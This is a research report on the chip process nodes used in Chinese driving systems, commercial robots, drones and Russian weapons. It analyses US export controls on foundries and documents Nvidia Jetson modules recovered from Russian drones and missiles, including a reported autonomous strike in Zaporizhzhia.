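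A mature node was enough for motorway driving, and chips of 16 nm to 12 nm, which US law counts as advanced, were enough for a form of city driving. All of these systems needed a human driver to watch the road and take over when the software failed, so the driver could correct many of its mistakes. In January 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, conceded that the company would have to replace the 14 nm computers in cars whose owners had paid for unsupervised driving.

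Larger models are one reason carmakers moved to 7 nm and below. Early systems ran a separate small network for each job, such as finding lane markings. Newer ones feed images from many high-resolution cameras into one large network that plans the car's path, which takes far more arithmetic and memory. Boulay expects the memory in cars to grow two- to fourfold.

Saving money is another reason to use a dense process, which let NIO and XPeng do with one chip what had taken several. NIO's own chip replaces four of Nvidia's Orin chips and saves about 10,000 yuan (roughly $1,400) per car, according to 虎嗅网, while XPeng's does the work of three at 40% of the cost.

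Marketing plays a part too. Tesla's current computer, which the trade press usually describes as a 7 nm design, has a lower rating than its Chinese rivals. Estimates for its pair of chips range from 100 to 500 TOPS. 虎嗅网 argues that Tesla relies instead on its software and the driving data from millions of cars. If so, some of the 700 to 1,280 TOPS in the newest Chinese cars is spare, or there mostly for marketing.

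Yet cheap cars have not stayed on 28 nm either. BYD puts its own 4 nm chip only into its luxury brand, Yangwang. Its small cars, such as the Seagull, which sells for under $10,000 in China, use either a cut-down Nvidia Orin, an 8 nm chip, or a 7 nm Horizon Journey chip. Gasgoo's *Horizon Robotics' Yu Kai Responds to BIS New Rules* (2026) reports that the Journey 6 series made its debut in the BYD system these cars use. At car volumes, chips from middle nodes are cheap enough that a buyer who is free to choose has little reason to use a 28 nm one for this job.

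### TSMC's halt and the foundry rule

Almost all of the Chinese driving chips in the table come from TSMC or Samsung. Huawei is the exception, because it lost access to TSMC in 2020. Since late 2024 the US government has tightened the conditions for the other companies three times.

In November 2024 TSMC told its Chinese AI-chip customers that it would stop shipping chips of 7 nm and below from 11 November, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly to Halt 7nm and Below Chip Shipments* (2024). Weeks earlier, news had come out that TSMC had made 7 nm chips for Huawei through an intermediary. The legal tool behind the halt was an "is informed" letter, which lets the US Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company without writing a new rule, according to The Express Tribune.

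TSMC's halt on AI chips for Chinese customers mostly did not cover car chips. According to Asia Times, TSMC could still make car and phone chips at 7 nm and below for Chinese customers, although the same article lists Horizon, Black Sesame, NIO and XPeng among the Chinese companies whose AI chips TSMC made. A driving chip is technically an AI chip, so the exemption must have depended on how the customer used the chip. Sources quoted by TrendForce described the halt as a project-by-project review, not a complete stop.

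The foundry rule of January 2025 was stricter on paper, but Chinese designers avoided its restrictions by keeping their chips under its ceiling of 30 billion transistors. The production dates show that the first two steps interfered little. XPeng began mass production of its chip in the third quarter of 2025, Li Auto in the second quarter of 2026, and BYD announced volume production of its 4 nm chip in May 2026. NIO had shipped about 150,000 of its own chips by March 2026.

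The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 stopped designers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China from using a chip's transistor count to clear export controls. *芯片管制收紧， 汽车智驾可能成为第一批受害者* (李, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet LatePost, reports that TSMC and Samsung have paused some Chinese customers' car chips, including products that had already reached trial production, packaging or testing.

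A Chinese designer can still ask BIS to classify a chip in advance, or the foundry can apply for a licence. Companies that already had a classification can continue as before. NIO told investors in early December that it has a classification for its driving chip. Black Sesame said earlier in 2026 that its new A2000 had passed a review by the US Commerce and Defense Departments. Each approval covers only one model, so a company must apply again for its next chip.

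Horizon, the largest independent supplier, is partway through BIS's review. Its founder, Yu Kai, wrote on 1 December that some but not all of its chips had reached the last step, and that approvals should arrive within one to three months. Yu Kai has an obvious interest in calming customers, but 李 cites a Morgan Stanley view that the chips behind about 90% of Horizon's shipments have passed the substantive part of the review and await only the formal ruling.

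Other applicants may wait much longer. Before the rule, an application usually took 8 to 12 months, and only a handful of Chinese companies applied. An industry source told 李 that more than 100 companies, with over 300 chips, are now in the queue, and that fewer than ten BIS staff handle such cases. Some in the industry fear a two-year wait. BIS is taking public comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster, so its terms could still change.

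#### Advertised speed as a legal problem

The performance figures that carmakers advertise may now bring their chips under export controls. A chip that actually performed 1,000 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second would have a total processing performance (TPP) of 8,000, and any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is a controlled AI chip, even in a car. Taking the advertised figures at face value, BYD's chip would score 5,600, XPeng's 6,000 and Li Auto's 10,240. Horizon's Journey 6P, at 560 trillion operations a second, would score 4,480, just under the threshold.

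NIO says its chip can stay in normal production, so BIS probably counted well under the advertised 1,000 TOPS. The advertised figure may include calculations skipped because they involve zeros, or calculations on lower-precision numbers, as Nvidia's Thor rating apparently does. One industry source told 李 that chips with moderate speed and a sales record should have an easier time than chips whose makers boasted of enormous computing power.

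#### Stock, switching and cost

Carmakers usually hold enough chips for four to six months. Moving a car model to another chip platform takes seven to eight months on average, according to a supplier whom 李 interviewed, because engineers have to readapt the software to each car's sensors. A carmaker that lost its supply on 19 November and started switching the same day would therefore run out of chips one to four months before the new platform was ready. If foreign foundries have not resumed deliveries by mid-2027, some models now on sale could go out of production.

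Carmakers have asked suppliers whether they could switch to Qualcomm, Nvidia or a Chinese chip that already has approval. Nvidia can sell finished driving chips to an ordinary Chinese carmaker without a licence, according to the export classifications of its car computers, and its foundry can rely on Nvidia's datasheet. The foundry rule may therefore move orders from Chinese chip designers to American ones. Several people in the supply chain told 李 that car buyers would hardly notice the change, though the Chinese designer could lose the customer permanently.

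Moving to a Chinese foundry is slower and more expensive. A chip designed for TSMC's process needs a new physical layout, adjusted circuit blocks, new masks (the stencils that print the circuit) and another trial run. New customers reportedly have to start with 12 nm wafers and increase their orders every quarter, usually for more than a year, before they can apply for 7 nm capacity. China's advanced production lines are also nearly full into 2027. Over the past few years, several Chinese designers of data-centre chips moved some or all of their orders home, but car companies, which care more about cost, were slower to do so.

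Horizon is trying a third approach, licensing its designs to carmakers, who arrange manufacturing with a foundry of their choice. *地平线创始人余凯回应 BIS 新规影响* (杨, 2026) reproduces a post in which Yu Kai credits this model for some chips that are still shipping. An industry source told 李 that only two buyers in China have taken on such projects. A Chinese carmaker that orders the chip from TSMC faces the same presumption as Horizon would.

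All of these companies could move back to older processes. TSMC has reportedly told Chinese customers without US approval that they may use processes such as 28 nm and 40 nm, which need no clearance under the foundry rule. However, 经济观察报's *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026), an investigation by a Chinese business newspaper, concludes that advanced driving chips can hardly go back to 28 nm. The companies' behaviour supports this, as they are joining a long queue for US approval, considering American chips or asking about 12 nm production in China. But the rule is only weeks old, so a redesign for 28 nm would not be visible yet. Horizon already sells a 28 nm chip, the Journey 2, which Yu Kai names among the products that can fill gaps for one another. Its 4 TOPS would suit a lane-keeping camera, but it could not replace a 560 TOPS processor.

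### How far a robot resembles a car

Cars and robots use similar cheap parts. Both have a range of sensors, safety functions that must work every time, and many motors, each with its own controller. The two shortages would therefore have affected a robot factory in much the same way. The expensive chips overlap too. Horizon sells its Sunrise series for robots alongside its car chips, and the foundry rule covers both in the same way.

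Cars differ from robots first in how much power they can spare for computing. A processor as fast as Nvidia's Thor, about 518 dense TOPS, would draw about 260 W at the 2 TOPS per watt of Horizon's 28 nm chip, against 130 W for the Thor module. An electric car on the motorway uses around 15,000 W, so the older process would cut its range by less than 1%. A humanoid that draws 300 W for everything else, with a battery that would last two hours without the computer, would run for 64 minutes instead of 84. Carmakers moved away from mature-node processors even though a car could use one more easily than most robots could.

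Part of the reason is size. Google's first TPU, a big 28 nm chip, reached 92 TOPS, so matching Thor would take about six of them. That is feasible in the boot of a car, but six large chips with their own memory and cooling would probably cost more than one small modern chip.

Volume matters even more for the choice of chip. Horizon had made 15 million Journey chips by September 2026 (Monika, 2026, *Horizon Robotics surpasses 15 million sets*), whereas humanoid makers worldwide shipped somewhere over 10,000 robots in 2025. Suppose a 7 nm chip costs $200 million to design. That is about $13 per chip when spread over 15 million cars, and $20,000 when spread over 10,000 robots. A 28 nm design might cost a quarter as much, which would still be $5,000 per robot. Humanoid makers therefore have to use chips designed for a larger market, and the newest of those are made on advanced nodes.

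This could change if robots sell in large numbers. Gasgoo's *44 Billion Yuan Floods into Embodied AI* (2026) reports that investors put nearly 43.8 billion yuan (about $6 billion) into Chinese robot AI in the first half of 2026, and that more than half went to the robots' "brains". Small drones already sell by the million, so a drone maker can afford its own chip at any node.

Certification delays robot makers less than carmakers. 虎嗅网 estimates that proving a car chip's reliability takes three to five years and data from millions of vehicles. A warehouse robot doesn't need comparable proof, so its maker can change processors about as fast as it can rewrite the software.

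Cars and robots differ most in their tasks. Roads have lanes, signs and rules, and a car has only a few things to control. Even so, carmakers went from 0.25 TOPS for lane keeping to 2.5 for motorway routes and 30 or more for city streets, always with a driver ready to take over. A robot that repeats one job on a conveyor belt is closer to the lane-keeping car, and an old chip may be enough for years. A household robot has to handle objects that nobody listed in advance, usually with no one ready to take the controls, although it can often stop and wait, unlike a car at 120 km/h.

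## The chips inside commercial robots and civilian drones

Most robot makers sell too few machines to pay for a chip of their own, so they choose from chips already made for phones, laptops, cars and developers. Specification sheets usually name the main computer, because customers who write their own software need to know it, but leave out almost everything else. People who take robots apart can identify some of the other parts, but they usually examine only one unit from one production batch. VerWey points out that the industry has no standard bill of materials, so one company's parts list is a poor guide to another's.

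### Main computers

The robots' makers named most of the computers in this table, but security researchers found the Allwinner and Rockchip chips when they examined the machines. The process node information comes from the chip companies and the trade press.

| Machine | Main computer or AI chip | Usual node | Factory | Standard or extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi's first robot vacuum (2016) | Allwinner R16 | 40 nm | not public | standard |
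| DJI Phantom 4 drone (2016) | Movidius Myriad 2, for vision | 28 nm | TSMC | standard |
| Skydio R1 drone (2018) | Nvidia Jetson TX1 | 20 nm | TSMC | standard |
| DJI Manifold 2, for industrial drones (2019) | Nvidia Jetson TX2 or Intel Core i7 | 16 or 14 nm | TSMC or Intel | extra |
| Skydio X10 drone (2023) | Nvidia Jetson Orin and a Qualcomm processor | 8 and 7 nm | Samsung and TSMC | standard |
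| Boston Dynamics Spot, four-legged | Nvidia Jetson Xavier NX | 12 nm | TSMC | extra |
| Unitree G1 humanoid, basic version | Rockchip RK3588 | 8 nm | Samsung | standard |
| Unitree G1 humanoid, EDU version | RK3588 plus Nvidia Jetson Orin NX | 8 nm | Samsung | dearer version |
| Unitree H1 humanoid | Intel Core i5 and i7 | 10 nm class | Intel | standard, Jetson extra |
| UBTech Walker X humanoid | Intel Core i7 and a small Nvidia graphics chip | 14 nm class | Intel and Samsung | standard |
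| Figure 02 humanoid | two Nvidia graphics modules | 8 nm or newer | Samsung or TSMC | standard |
| Tesla Optimus humanoid | Tesla's own car chip | 14 nm, later 7 nm class | Samsung | standard |

Nearly all of the humanoids and newer drones use middle nodes. Chinese factories made none of the processors in the table that are newer than 28 nm, not even the one a Chinese company designed. Rockchip, based in Fuzhou, rates the AI accelerator in its RK3588 at 6 TOPS. That gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 50, roughly a hundredth of the export limit for AI chips, although the chip is far too modern to count as an old one.

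The basic G1 probably couldn't run a large robot model on board at a useful speed. One run of π0.5, a robot model that several groups tested, takes about 2.7 trillion operations. A 6 TOPS accelerator that achieved 30% of its peak would take 1.5 seconds per run, and few accelerators achieve that much on such models. But Unitree doesn't sell the basic G1 for that purpose. According to its May 2026 listing prospectus, the basic G1, R1 and H2 carry out standard commands such as walking, running and dancing. Owners of the EDU versions can add their own models, programs and hardware.

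Unitree had also not put its own general-purpose robot model into its products at scale by the time it filed. It was testing a model in its own factory, where robots assembled joint motors. The Jetson in an EDU robot therefore mainly serves customers' experiments. Its inclusion is good evidence that researchers want Nvidia's hardware and software, but weak evidence that the robots Unitree sells today need an 8 nm AI chip.

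Tesla's and Figure's humanoids are stronger evidence that robots need advanced chips, because both companies want them to handle objects using large neural networks that run on board. Figure runs a slow model for understanding the scene on one of its robot's two graphics modules and a fast model for movement on the other. Neither company's robot has a long commercial record, though. According to Unitree's prospectus, Figure shipped around 150 robots in 2025, a number Figure has not confirmed, and Tesla uses its Optimus robot mainly for its own development and testing.

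Factory arms need much less computing. Some makers, including Germany's KUKA, build their controllers around industrial PCs with Intel processors, so the process nodes of their chips trail the PC market by some years. VerWey describes a typical arm as having six or seven motors, little sensing beyond the joints, and an optional camera system.

#### Drones that flew on older chips

The older drones in the table are better evidence of what mature-node chips can do than any specification sheet, because the public bought and flew them. In 2016 DJI's Phantom 4 could brake or steer around obstacles ahead of it and follow a person chosen on the screen, and a 28 nm chip handled much of the vision work. In 2018 Skydio's R1 could follow a runner through woods by itself using 13 cameras. Its 20 nm processor, the same design as the Jetson Nano's, is slightly too new to count as mature.

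Skydio later moved to newer chips, and its X10 can do more, including fly in the dark. DJI does not name the processors in its current consumer drones. Its industrial drones do not need the Manifold computer to fly. Customers add it to run their own software. DJI rates the current Manifold 3 at 100 TOPS, and reaching that speed in such a small box almost certainly requires an advanced-node chip.

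A 28 nm or 20 nm chip was therefore enough for a commercial camera drone that avoids trees and follows its owner. The makers' later move to 8 nm shows that they preferred better chips once these were affordable.

### Motors, sensors and power

An electric joint usually has a small circuit board with a microcontroller and at least six power transistors, which switch current through the motor's three sets of coils. Unitree also puts two magnetic sensors in each joint to measure its angle. Its H2 humanoid has 31 joints, which means about 31 microcontrollers, 186 power transistors and 62 angle sensors, excluding the hands. Unitree's most elaborate hand, the Dex5-1, has 20 joints and 94 touch sensors.

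| Group | Typical node |
|---|---|
| Motor microcontrollers | 90 to 40 nm |
| Chips that drive the transistors or measure current | 180 nm or older to 90 nm |
| Power transistors | no meaningful node; makers grade them by voltage and resistance |
| Tilt and angle sensors | mostly 130 nm or older |
| Image sensors | mostly 28 nm or older |
| Depth processor in Intel's RealSense D400 cameras | 28 nm |
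| Main memory | 10 nm class |

The depth processor does perception work that the main computer would otherwise have to do. It compares the images from two small cameras and calculates the distance to each point. Many research robots, including Unitree's G1, carry a depth camera of this kind. Main memory is an exception, since the fast low-power memory beside a Jetson processor comes from some of the most modern production lines. Unitree reports that the price of memory and some other chips rose sharply in early 2026, while the prices of its other main materials barely changed.

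For these cheaper parts, the United States mostly depends on China. China supplies most of the motor controllers, batteries and laser scanners in robots, according to Gavekal Technologies research cited by KrASIA in a report first published by Nikkei Asia. The joints' motor units make up 40% to 60% of a humanoid's hardware cost. In July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, put advanced mobile robots on a list of restricted foreign equipment. To sell a new model in 2028, a company that assembles advanced robots in the United States must use more than 65% domestic parts by value, and Gavekal doubts that many will manage it.

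### What Unitree buys

Unitree is the best-documented robot maker because it had to publish its accounts to list on the Shanghai stock exchange. It is also the largest. In 2025 it sold 23,037 four-legged robots and 5,215 humanoids, and shipped 5,511 humanoids. TrendForce, citing the Chinese business newspaper 21jinji, puts Unitree's world share at about 32% for humanoids and nearly 70% for four-legged robots.

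Unitree spent 794 million yuan (about $110 million) on materials in 2025, according to the accounts in its prospectus. Mechanical parts made up 51% of this, electronic components 22%, and electrical goods such as batteries and cables another 22%. Electronic components include circuit boards, capacitors and antennas as well as chips, so these figures do not show how much Unitree spends on processors.

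Unitree bought about 20% of its materials by value as imported goods, through agents in China. That comes to about 5,000 yuan (roughly $700) for each of the 31,748 robots it built in 2025. Nvidia launched the 16 GB Orin NX module at $599 for large orders, so the import budget would cover about one per robot, with little left for Intel processors, cameras or foreign transistors. Most Unitree robots must ship without one, which makes sense because so many are small four-legged machines for consumers.

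Unitree does not name the imported goods. Kharon, an American company that researches sanctions and trade risks, tried to identify them from the catalogues of Unitree's suppliers. One supplier, Beijing Plink AI Technology, provides modules and development boards from an international brand, and the only one Kharon found in its related online listings was Nvidia's Jetson. Another, Shanghai Yaoli, provides cameras and core boards, and a Chinese trade post describes it as a distributor of Intel's RealSense cameras and small computers. A third, Weikeng, sells American and European chips and power transistors. These matches are plausible but indirect, because a distributor's catalogue does not prove what Unitree ordered.

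Unitree's purchases from Yaoli give a rough test of whether Unitree is moving away from foreign parts. Unitree paid Yaoli 4.3 million yuan in 2023, 11.7 million in 2024 and 37.3 million in 2025, or about 1,350, 1,500 and 1,170 yuan per robot built. The drop in 2025 could easily come from selling more cheap models, so there is no clear sign of a switch by the end of that year.

Unitree says it develops all its technology in-house. It has a good case for its motors, gearboxes, laser scanners and computer boards, but it does not design the processors on those boards. Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, told Kharon that the 20% figure understates the company's dependence, because Chinese suppliers themselves rely on foreign parts and machines. The figure is probably too low, though nobody has estimated by how much.

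Nvidia's robot modules fall below the performance limits, so the US government could cut Unitree off from them only by acting against the company. Kharon reports that Unitree's four-legged robots have drilled alongside Chinese soldiers, and that the Pentagon briefly listed the company as an alleged Chinese military company. Being on that list does not in itself mean that exports to Unitree require a licence, though the military end-user rule could require one. Unitree pledged in 2022 not to arm its robots.

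Unitree warned investors in August 2026 that export controls could disrupt its supply of imported parts, according to DealStreetAsia's *Humanoid robot maker Unitree targets $9b valuation in Shanghai IPO*. The company earned 13.3% of its 2025 revenue in the United States, so it could lose American customers as well as American chips.

### Nvidia's reference robot and the price of a Thor

In June 2026 Nvidia chose Unitree's hardware for its own showcase robot. China Daily's *Nvidia to partner with Unitree Robotics on robotics system* (2026) describes a complete research robot that combines Unitree's H2, a Jetson Thor computer, hands from the Singaporean company Sharpa, and Nvidia's GR00T robot models and simulation software. The body has 31 joints and each hand has 25 degrees of freedom. The article does not specify which Thor module the robot carries, but it is probably the T5000, the faster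 of the two that Nvidia sold at the time.

Nvidia plans to sell the system, which puts its most advanced robot computer inside a Chinese robot, to researchers at institutions such as Stanford University. Unitree robots were already a common choice there. KrASIA reports that an American trade association checked 31 papers led by US universities that used humanoid or four-legged robots and found Unitree machines in 28 of them. July's restrictions on foreign robots do not affect models already on sale in the United States, but they will make it harder to bring in new ones.

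Such a computer is too expensive for most robots. In *NVIDIA Jetson Thor Targets Advanced Humanoid Applications* (2025), TrendForce lists the Thor development kit at $3,499 and its Orin predecessor at $1,499, and expects makers of robots for simpler tasks to stay with cheaper chips. Thor is better value only for makers that need its speed. Measured in dense 8-bit operations, it is about 3.8 times as fast as the AGX Orin for 2.3 times the price.

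| Unitree robot | Starting price | Thor kit as a share of that price |
|---|---|---|
| Go2 Air, four-legged | under 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) | 250% |
| R1 Air, humanoid | 29,900 yuan (about $4,200) | 83% |
| G1, humanoid | 85,000 yuan (about $12,000) | 29% |

A robot maker would pay somewhat less by buying modules instead of kits, but not enough to change much how the computer's price compares with the robot's. Even Nvidia's $249 Orin Nano Super kit costs more than a sixth as much as a Go2 Air.

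TrendForce's August 2025 forecast that the humanoid chip market would pass $48 million by 2028 supports the same conclusion. Unitree's shipments and market share imply that companies shipped about 17,000 humanoids in 2025, so $48 million would be about $2,800 per robot even if shipments did not grow. If they grow, that sum would cover a Thor in only a minority of humanoids. The forecast may well be too low, because TrendForce made it before the full 2025 sales were known.

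In July 2026 Nvidia announced two more modules, the T2000 and T3000, whose names suggest they rank below the T4000. If they cost about as much as the Orin modules they would replace, robot makers who now use 8 nm chips will have a reason to switch to 4 nm-class chips even if they don't need the extra speed. Robots would then carry newer chips on average, and anyone judging from parts lists would overestimate how advanced a chip robots need.

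### Chinese replacements

Chinese companies sell several alternatives to Nvidia's modules. D-Robotics, which came out of the car-chip company Horizon, has the widest range.

| Chip or board | Company | Advertised TOPS | Usual node | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RK3588 | Rockchip | 6 | 8 nm | Samsung |
| RDK X3 | D-Robotics | 5 | 16 nm | TSMC |
| RDK S100 | D-Robotics | 80 | probably 7 nm | not public, probably TSMC |
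| RDK S600 | D-Robotics | 560 | probably 7 nm | not public, probably TSMC |
| Ascend 310 | Huawei | up to 22 | 12 nm | TSMC until 2020 |

Robot makers do not publish how they divide their chip purchases among suppliers, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the market each supplier holds. Market share also depends on whether one counts robots or revenue. The EDU version of Unitree's G1 contains both a Rockchip processor and an Nvidia module, so Rockchip could be in the most robots while Nvidia earns most of the revenue.

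These chips are Chinese designs, but most of them depend on foreign factories, and this became more of a problem in November 2026. Rockchip's RK3588 is slower than any Jetson that Nvidia now sells, but the tightened foundry rule covers it because Samsung makes it at 8 nm. New supply could stop unless BIS has already classified the chip or grants Samsung a licence. Ordinary Chinese robot makers can still buy Nvidia's much faster modules without a licence. A robot company that replaced Nvidia with a Chinese chip to protect itself from US controls could therefore end up more exposed to them, at least until Chinese factories can supply the same parts.

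#### What it costs to leave Nvidia

Switching suppliers for a motor microcontroller takes little work. The Chinese company GigaDevice sells parts that closely match the widely used STM32 family from the European company STMicroelectronics, including the pin arrangement on many models. An engineer may need to adjust and retest the code but usually does not need to redesign the circuit board.

An AI chip is much harder to replace, because researchers write most robot models for Nvidia's CUDA software. To move a model to a D-Robotics, Rockchip or Huawei chip, engineers convert it with that company's own tools, usually reduce its numbers to 8 bits, rewrite any operations the chip does not support, and check that the robot still moves properly. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, software changes alone made Huawei's Ascend 310P more than twice as fast.

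The chips are good enough for some of this work, since D-Robotics' S100 ran a purpose-built robot model faster than Nvidia's Orin NX. But a robot maker that chooses them over Nvidia's gives up ready-made software and its large community of users.

No robot maker has published its switching costs, so this rough estimate assumes that ten engineers would need six months and cost 3 million yuan (about $420,000) in total. Unitree could spread that over the 5,215 humanoids it sold in 2025, at about 575 yuan each. Leju, a Chinese competitor, sold 609 full-size humanoids in the three years to 2025, according to Unitree's prospectus, so the same work would cost it nearly 5,000 yuan per robot. The estimate leaves out delays and lost sales, and a company that changes its models every few months would have to repeat part of the work each time.

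Switching chips would also create work for customers. Unitree has published 43 open-source projects since 2018, covering simulation, training and control, and many of its buyers are universities and technology companies that build on that code. A laboratory that has tuned its own models for a Jetson would have to redo that work if its next robot came with a different chip. Makers of robot vacuums and camera drones have less of this problem because they write nearly all of the software themselves and their customers don't work with it.

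## Parts recovered from Russian weapons

The United States requires a licence to send Russia almost any chip, old or new, and normally refuses to grant one. Russian arms makers therefore cannot buy chips on an open market as civilian robot makers do, and the parts in Russian drones and missiles show what a state at war can get despite these controls.

### The War & Sanctions database

Ukraine publishes most of the evidence in a database of foreign parts from Russian and Iranian weapons, on a government portal called War & Sanctions. On 7 December 2023, the National Agency on Corruption Prevention (NACP, 2023) announced the launch of the database, which then listed more than 2,000 parts. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, the military intelligence service, now maintains the database, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2026).

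Investigators open wreckage and read the markings on its circuit boards and chips. In *Western-made parts keep ending up in Russian and Iranian weapons*, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions envoy, describes a Lancet, a Russian attack drone, that air defences shot down over central Kyiv. Investigators found about 50 foreign parts in it, from the United States, South Korea, Japan and four European countries. Several dated from after 2022. Date markings can show that a part was made after Western governments restricted sales to Russia.

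War & Sanctions' *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025), a typical entry, contains a photograph, the name "NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit", the manufacturer, the country where it is headquartered, a publication date and a request for information about the part's origin. It doesn't list the process node or the number of drones that carried the part. Because entries list the country of the manufacturer's headquarters, an "American" part may come from a factory elsewhere. Samsung, for example, makes Nvidia's Orin chip in South Korea.

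The War & Sanctions database listed 4,876 components from 170 weapon units on 27 June 2025, according to a copy of its main page, *Components in the aggressor's weapon*. By 13 November 2026, *Foreign components in weapons* listed 6,377 components from 214 units, an average increase of about 90 components a month. The units appear to be models and variants, not individual wrecks.

*Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (2026), by the American lawyer Mitch Jackson, found only nine Nvidia products in the November version, or about one in every 700 entries. They come from the Lancet, the V2U, the Geran-2, the S-71M missile, the Klyn, and reconnaissance drones from the Russian company Zala, including its T-20. Most are Jetson modules or processors. Even if each of the nine came from a different weapon unit, only about 4% of the 214 units would contain an Nvidia part.

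As Jackson points out, the nine records don't show how many weapons contained the chips, because one entry could stand for a single experimental drone or for thousands of identical ones. The search may also miss some Nvidia chips, because investigators could list a finished computer under the company that assembled it. For example, the portal's list of manufacturers includes AVerMedia, a Taiwanese company that sells video equipment and computers built around Jetson modules. Jackson's list also doesn't include the Molniya, the drone in the best-known AI case of 2026.

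### Drones that fly on ordinary electronics

Geran drones are Russian versions of the Iranian Shahed, a one-way attack drone. The Geran-2 has a propeller, and the newer Geran-3 and Geran-4 have jet engines. Most Geran drones carry no AI computer and fly to coordinates that the crew enters before launch, which takes little more computing than keeping a hobby drone level and on course.

American and German companies make many of the parts in Geran drones. According to DroneXL, American manufacturers make half of the components in the Geran-3, and every Geran variant contains German transistors. The transistors most likely come from Infineon, Germany's largest chipmaker, which is on the portal's list of manufacturers. According to Militarnyi's *Geran-4's On-Board Computer* (2026), American companies, including Texas Instruments, make more than three-quarters of the computer's electronic parts.

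These percentages count a main processor the same as a voltage regulator, and they are a poor guide to how hard each part would be to replace. Many of these chips have close Chinese equivalents, and the Chinese chipmakers GigaDevice and Geehy are already on the portal's list. Russia has probably kept using American parts because it could still get them and because redesigning a working circuit board takes time.

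Neither the portal pages nor the press reports give a process node for these chips. Microcontrollers and signal processors for flight control are typically made on mature processes, between 180 nm and 40 nm. The Raspberry Pi, which investigators have found in some Gerans, is a partial exception because the main chip in its fifth version is a 16 nm part.

Some of these weapons can find a target without AI. In August 2026 Defence Intelligence published information on parts of a passive radar seeker that Russia has begun fitting to the Geran-2 to find and attack Ukrainian radar stations and air-defence systems. This type of seeker homes in on the radar's own signal, which requires signal processing that older chips do well and doesn't require a neural network.

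The ordinary Gerans are the clearest example of an effective weapon that needs only mature-node chips. Limits on AI chips matter least for these drones, because they fly to fixed coordinates and don't run AI.

### Weapons with an AI computer

The table covers the weapons in which investigators or journalists have described an AI computer. The process nodes are those the trade press usually gives for each Nvidia chip.

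| Weapon | AI computer | Usual node | Who chooses the target, according to published accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet drone | Jetson-based module, usually described as a TX2 | 16 nm | an operator |
| V2U drone | Chinese minicomputer with a Jetson Orin | 8 nm | the drone |
| Some Geran-2 drones | Jetson Orin, in one case the Orin Nano kit | 8 nm | an operator can, by radio |
| Some Molniya drones | Jetson Orin | 8 nm | an operator picks the site and the drone picks the object |
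| S-71M cruise missile | Jetson Orin NX 16GB | 8 nm | not known |

All of these are middle nodes. None of the five weapons carries a Thor, and no one has identified an AI computer in any of them as a mature-node part.

The Lancet has the longest public record. NACP (2024) added the drone's parts to the database in February 2024, when it could track a target by camera but attacked only after an operator's command. A later update, covered by the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, described 62 components in the Lancet and a smaller drone, the Scalpel, including the Jetson-based modules. Operators still steer both drones in real time. Defence Intelligence noted attempts to add some autonomous guidance to the Lancet, and the Jetson may handle automatic target tracking.

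In June 2025, Ukraine's Defence Intelligence published the parts of the V2U, a drone it said can search for and select targets by itself, dev.ua reports. The drone's computer is a Leetop A203, a Chinese product that contains a Jetson Orin. The drone has only one satellite-navigation module, which the agency took as a sign that its makers had stopped relying on satellite signals because Ukraine jams them. It probably navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the ground.

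That same month, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian military electronics expert known as Flash, published photographs of a downed Geran-2 with a camera and a Jetson Orin. The drone also had a radio link that let an operator control it manually from up to 150 km away, according to Vlad Litnarovych's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone*. So finding an AI computer in a weapon doesn't show that the weapon flies without a human. In this drone, the computer may have been meant to help the operator or to take over if Ukraine jammed the link.

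Least is known about the missile. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) announced on 12 August 2026 that it had found a Jetson Orin in the S-71M Monochrome, a new Russian air-launched missile. The agency said only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* identifies it as the Orin NX 16GB, rated at up to 157 TOPS, and reports that military analysts think it processes camera images in the last part of the flight. Jackson notes that Ukrainian intelligence has not publicly confirmed the chip's full role.

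The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, dates the module's manufacture to March 2025 and HotHardware dates it to October 2025, both from markings that Ukrainian intelligence published. Either date is more than three years after the United States tightened its controls on Russia. Nvidia replied that "pre-owned Jetsons are available through many reseller channels" and that it cannot track products after selling them, according to OODA Loop, a security news service. A second-hand sale is possible, but the module was at most 17 months old when Ukraine announced the find, and perhaps only 10, so a reseller could just as easily have sold it new.

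### The strike of 6 July 2026

On 24 August 2026, the New York Times reported that a Russian Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing drone, had picked its own final target and killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. The newspaper relied on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators, who had examined the wreckage of that drone and of other Molniyas that had hit the city.

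Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by an independent Russian news outlet, explains why these people believe the drones were autonomous. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. The one that killed the three civilians flew in a group of about six, and none of them transmitted radio signals. Investigators found Jetson Orin computers inside the drones. The data was not encrypted, so they could examine the terrain images that kept the drone on course and code that, they said, showed which kinds of object it had learned to recognise and attack.

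By this account, a human operator sent the drone to a particular gas station. As it approached, the software on the Jetson Orin was supposed to pick out an object there to hit, such as a propane tank. "Machines are making decisions to strike," Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, told the newspaper.

A Russian drone guided by an Nvidia Jetson Orin was heading for a gas station's tanks when it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall, and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The Insider names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians.

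The newspaper sent Nvidia its photographs of the recovered hardware. Nvidia confirmed that they showed the Jetson Orin, a civilian module that costs a few hundred dollars, and denied selling it in Russia. As with the missile, Nvidia said that the modules are widely available from other sellers and that it cannot track each device after a sale.

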